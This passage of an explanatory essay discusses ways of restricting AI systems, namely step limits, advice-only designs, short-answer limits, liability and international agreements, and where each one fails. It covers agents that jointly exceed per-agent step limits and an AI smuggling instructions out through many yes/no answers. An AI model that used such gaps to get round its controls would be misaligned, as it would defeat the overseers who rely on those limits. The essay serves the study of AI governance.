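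When several agents work together, he would count their actions jointly. But he has no solution for agents that cooperate without knowing it, so ten agents could each stay within a limit of ten steps and together complete a harmful plan of a hundred steps.

A limit on steps can also keep a system from finishing a user's task. The old telephone selector, if limited to five tries, would fail whenever the first five lines were engaged. It could ask an operator to let it continue, but the limit's benefit would then depend on whether the operator considers the whole sequence or just presses "continue". Stopping at the limit is also unsafe in the middle of some jobs.

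### Systems that only answer questions

A system that only answers questions leaves every action to people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in 2025. It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. They want it to help with research and to check other AI systems by estimating whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm.

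A pharmacist could ask such a system which drugs are likely to run short, then decide what to order. A wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, and the pharmacist can compare it with other sources or ignore it.

But if the pharmacist always follows the advice, the system can bring about anything the pharmacist can do. Although the system can only produce text, its effects include every order the pharmacist places. Restricting a system to giving advice makes it safer only to the extent that people are willing and able to reject bad advice.

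Chin and colleagues describe a case in which human review didn't stop a harmful AI suggestion. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a cup called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. According to the company's investigation, an AI tool had suggested the slogan, "Thwack it on the table", when asked for a rhyme. Many people thought the slogan mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. A boycott followed, and the company fired its chief executive. The AI's suggestion contributed to this harm even though the AI had no access to the company's advertising.

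At Ashby's rate of 10 bits per word, the slogan has about 50 bits in English, but limiting an AI to even shorter answers doesn't limit the harm they can cause. Suppose a hospital asks an AI whether a batch of medicine is safe, and the AI can only answer yes or no. That answer is a single bit, yet a wrong "yes" could poison 400 patients.

Restricting an AI to short answers makes it harder for it to smuggle out detailed instructions. An AI that answers only yes or no would need at least 10,000 answers to pass on an arbitrary 10,000-bit computer program. But the restriction gives no protection against one wrong decision. To reduce the harm a wrong answer can cause, the hospital has to change what follows from the answer, for example by requiring a laboratory test before anyone receives the medicine.

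Yampolskiy objects to AI advisers for a different reason, arguing that a superintelligent adviser must have values that differ from ours to be very useful. This doesn't follow, because a pharmacist can want exactly what a patient wants and still give useful advice by knowing more about drugs. The harder problem is that a patient who knows nothing about drugs can't tell good advice from bad, even when free to refuse it.

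Relying on an AI's answers can also leave people less able to manage without them. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The experiment shows that keeping an AI from acting doesn't by itself preserve people's ability to act without it, though it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

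### Losing to unrestricted competitors

A company that restricts its AI may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, that it works without supervision. In tests, restrictions have sometimes greatly reduced the share of tasks that agents complete and sometimes barely reduced it. Where the loss is large, a careful company might go out of business and leave the market to careless ones. In this argument, the company is the regulator, its rivals' decisions are the disturbances, and the acceptable outcome is staying in business.

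Laws can change whether restricting an AI agent is profitable. Suppose an unrestricted agent earns its owner 10 dollars more per job than a restricted one, but once in 10,000 jobs it causes 500,000 dollars of damage to other people, an average of 50 dollars per job. The restricted agent is more profitable only if the owner has to pay more than a fifth of the damage.

Liability works less well for catastrophes. Damage of 500 billion dollars once in 10 billion jobs also averages 50 dollars per job, but a company worth 5 billion dollars can pay at most 1% of the damage, or an average of 50 cents per job. The owner can then still expect to earn more from the unrestricted agent. For risks of this size, a government would have to require either restrictions in advance or insurance that covers far more than the company is worth.

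Osogami wants penalties for developers and operators who ignore his limits on steps, and he accepts that the limits would slow the growth of autonomous AI, which is part of their purpose. Rules that apply to every competitor also remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, although companies in other countries may not have to follow them and criminals won't obey them.

Governments face the same pressure as companies. Chin and colleagues discuss the argument that a country must use AI in warfare because its enemies might. They compare this to the nuclear arms race, in which each side's attempt to protect itself increased the danger to everyone. An agreement could make restraint safer for each country, but only if each could check that the others were complying. This would be harder than counting missiles, which is already difficult, because a list of the actions software may take is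 much easier to change in secret.
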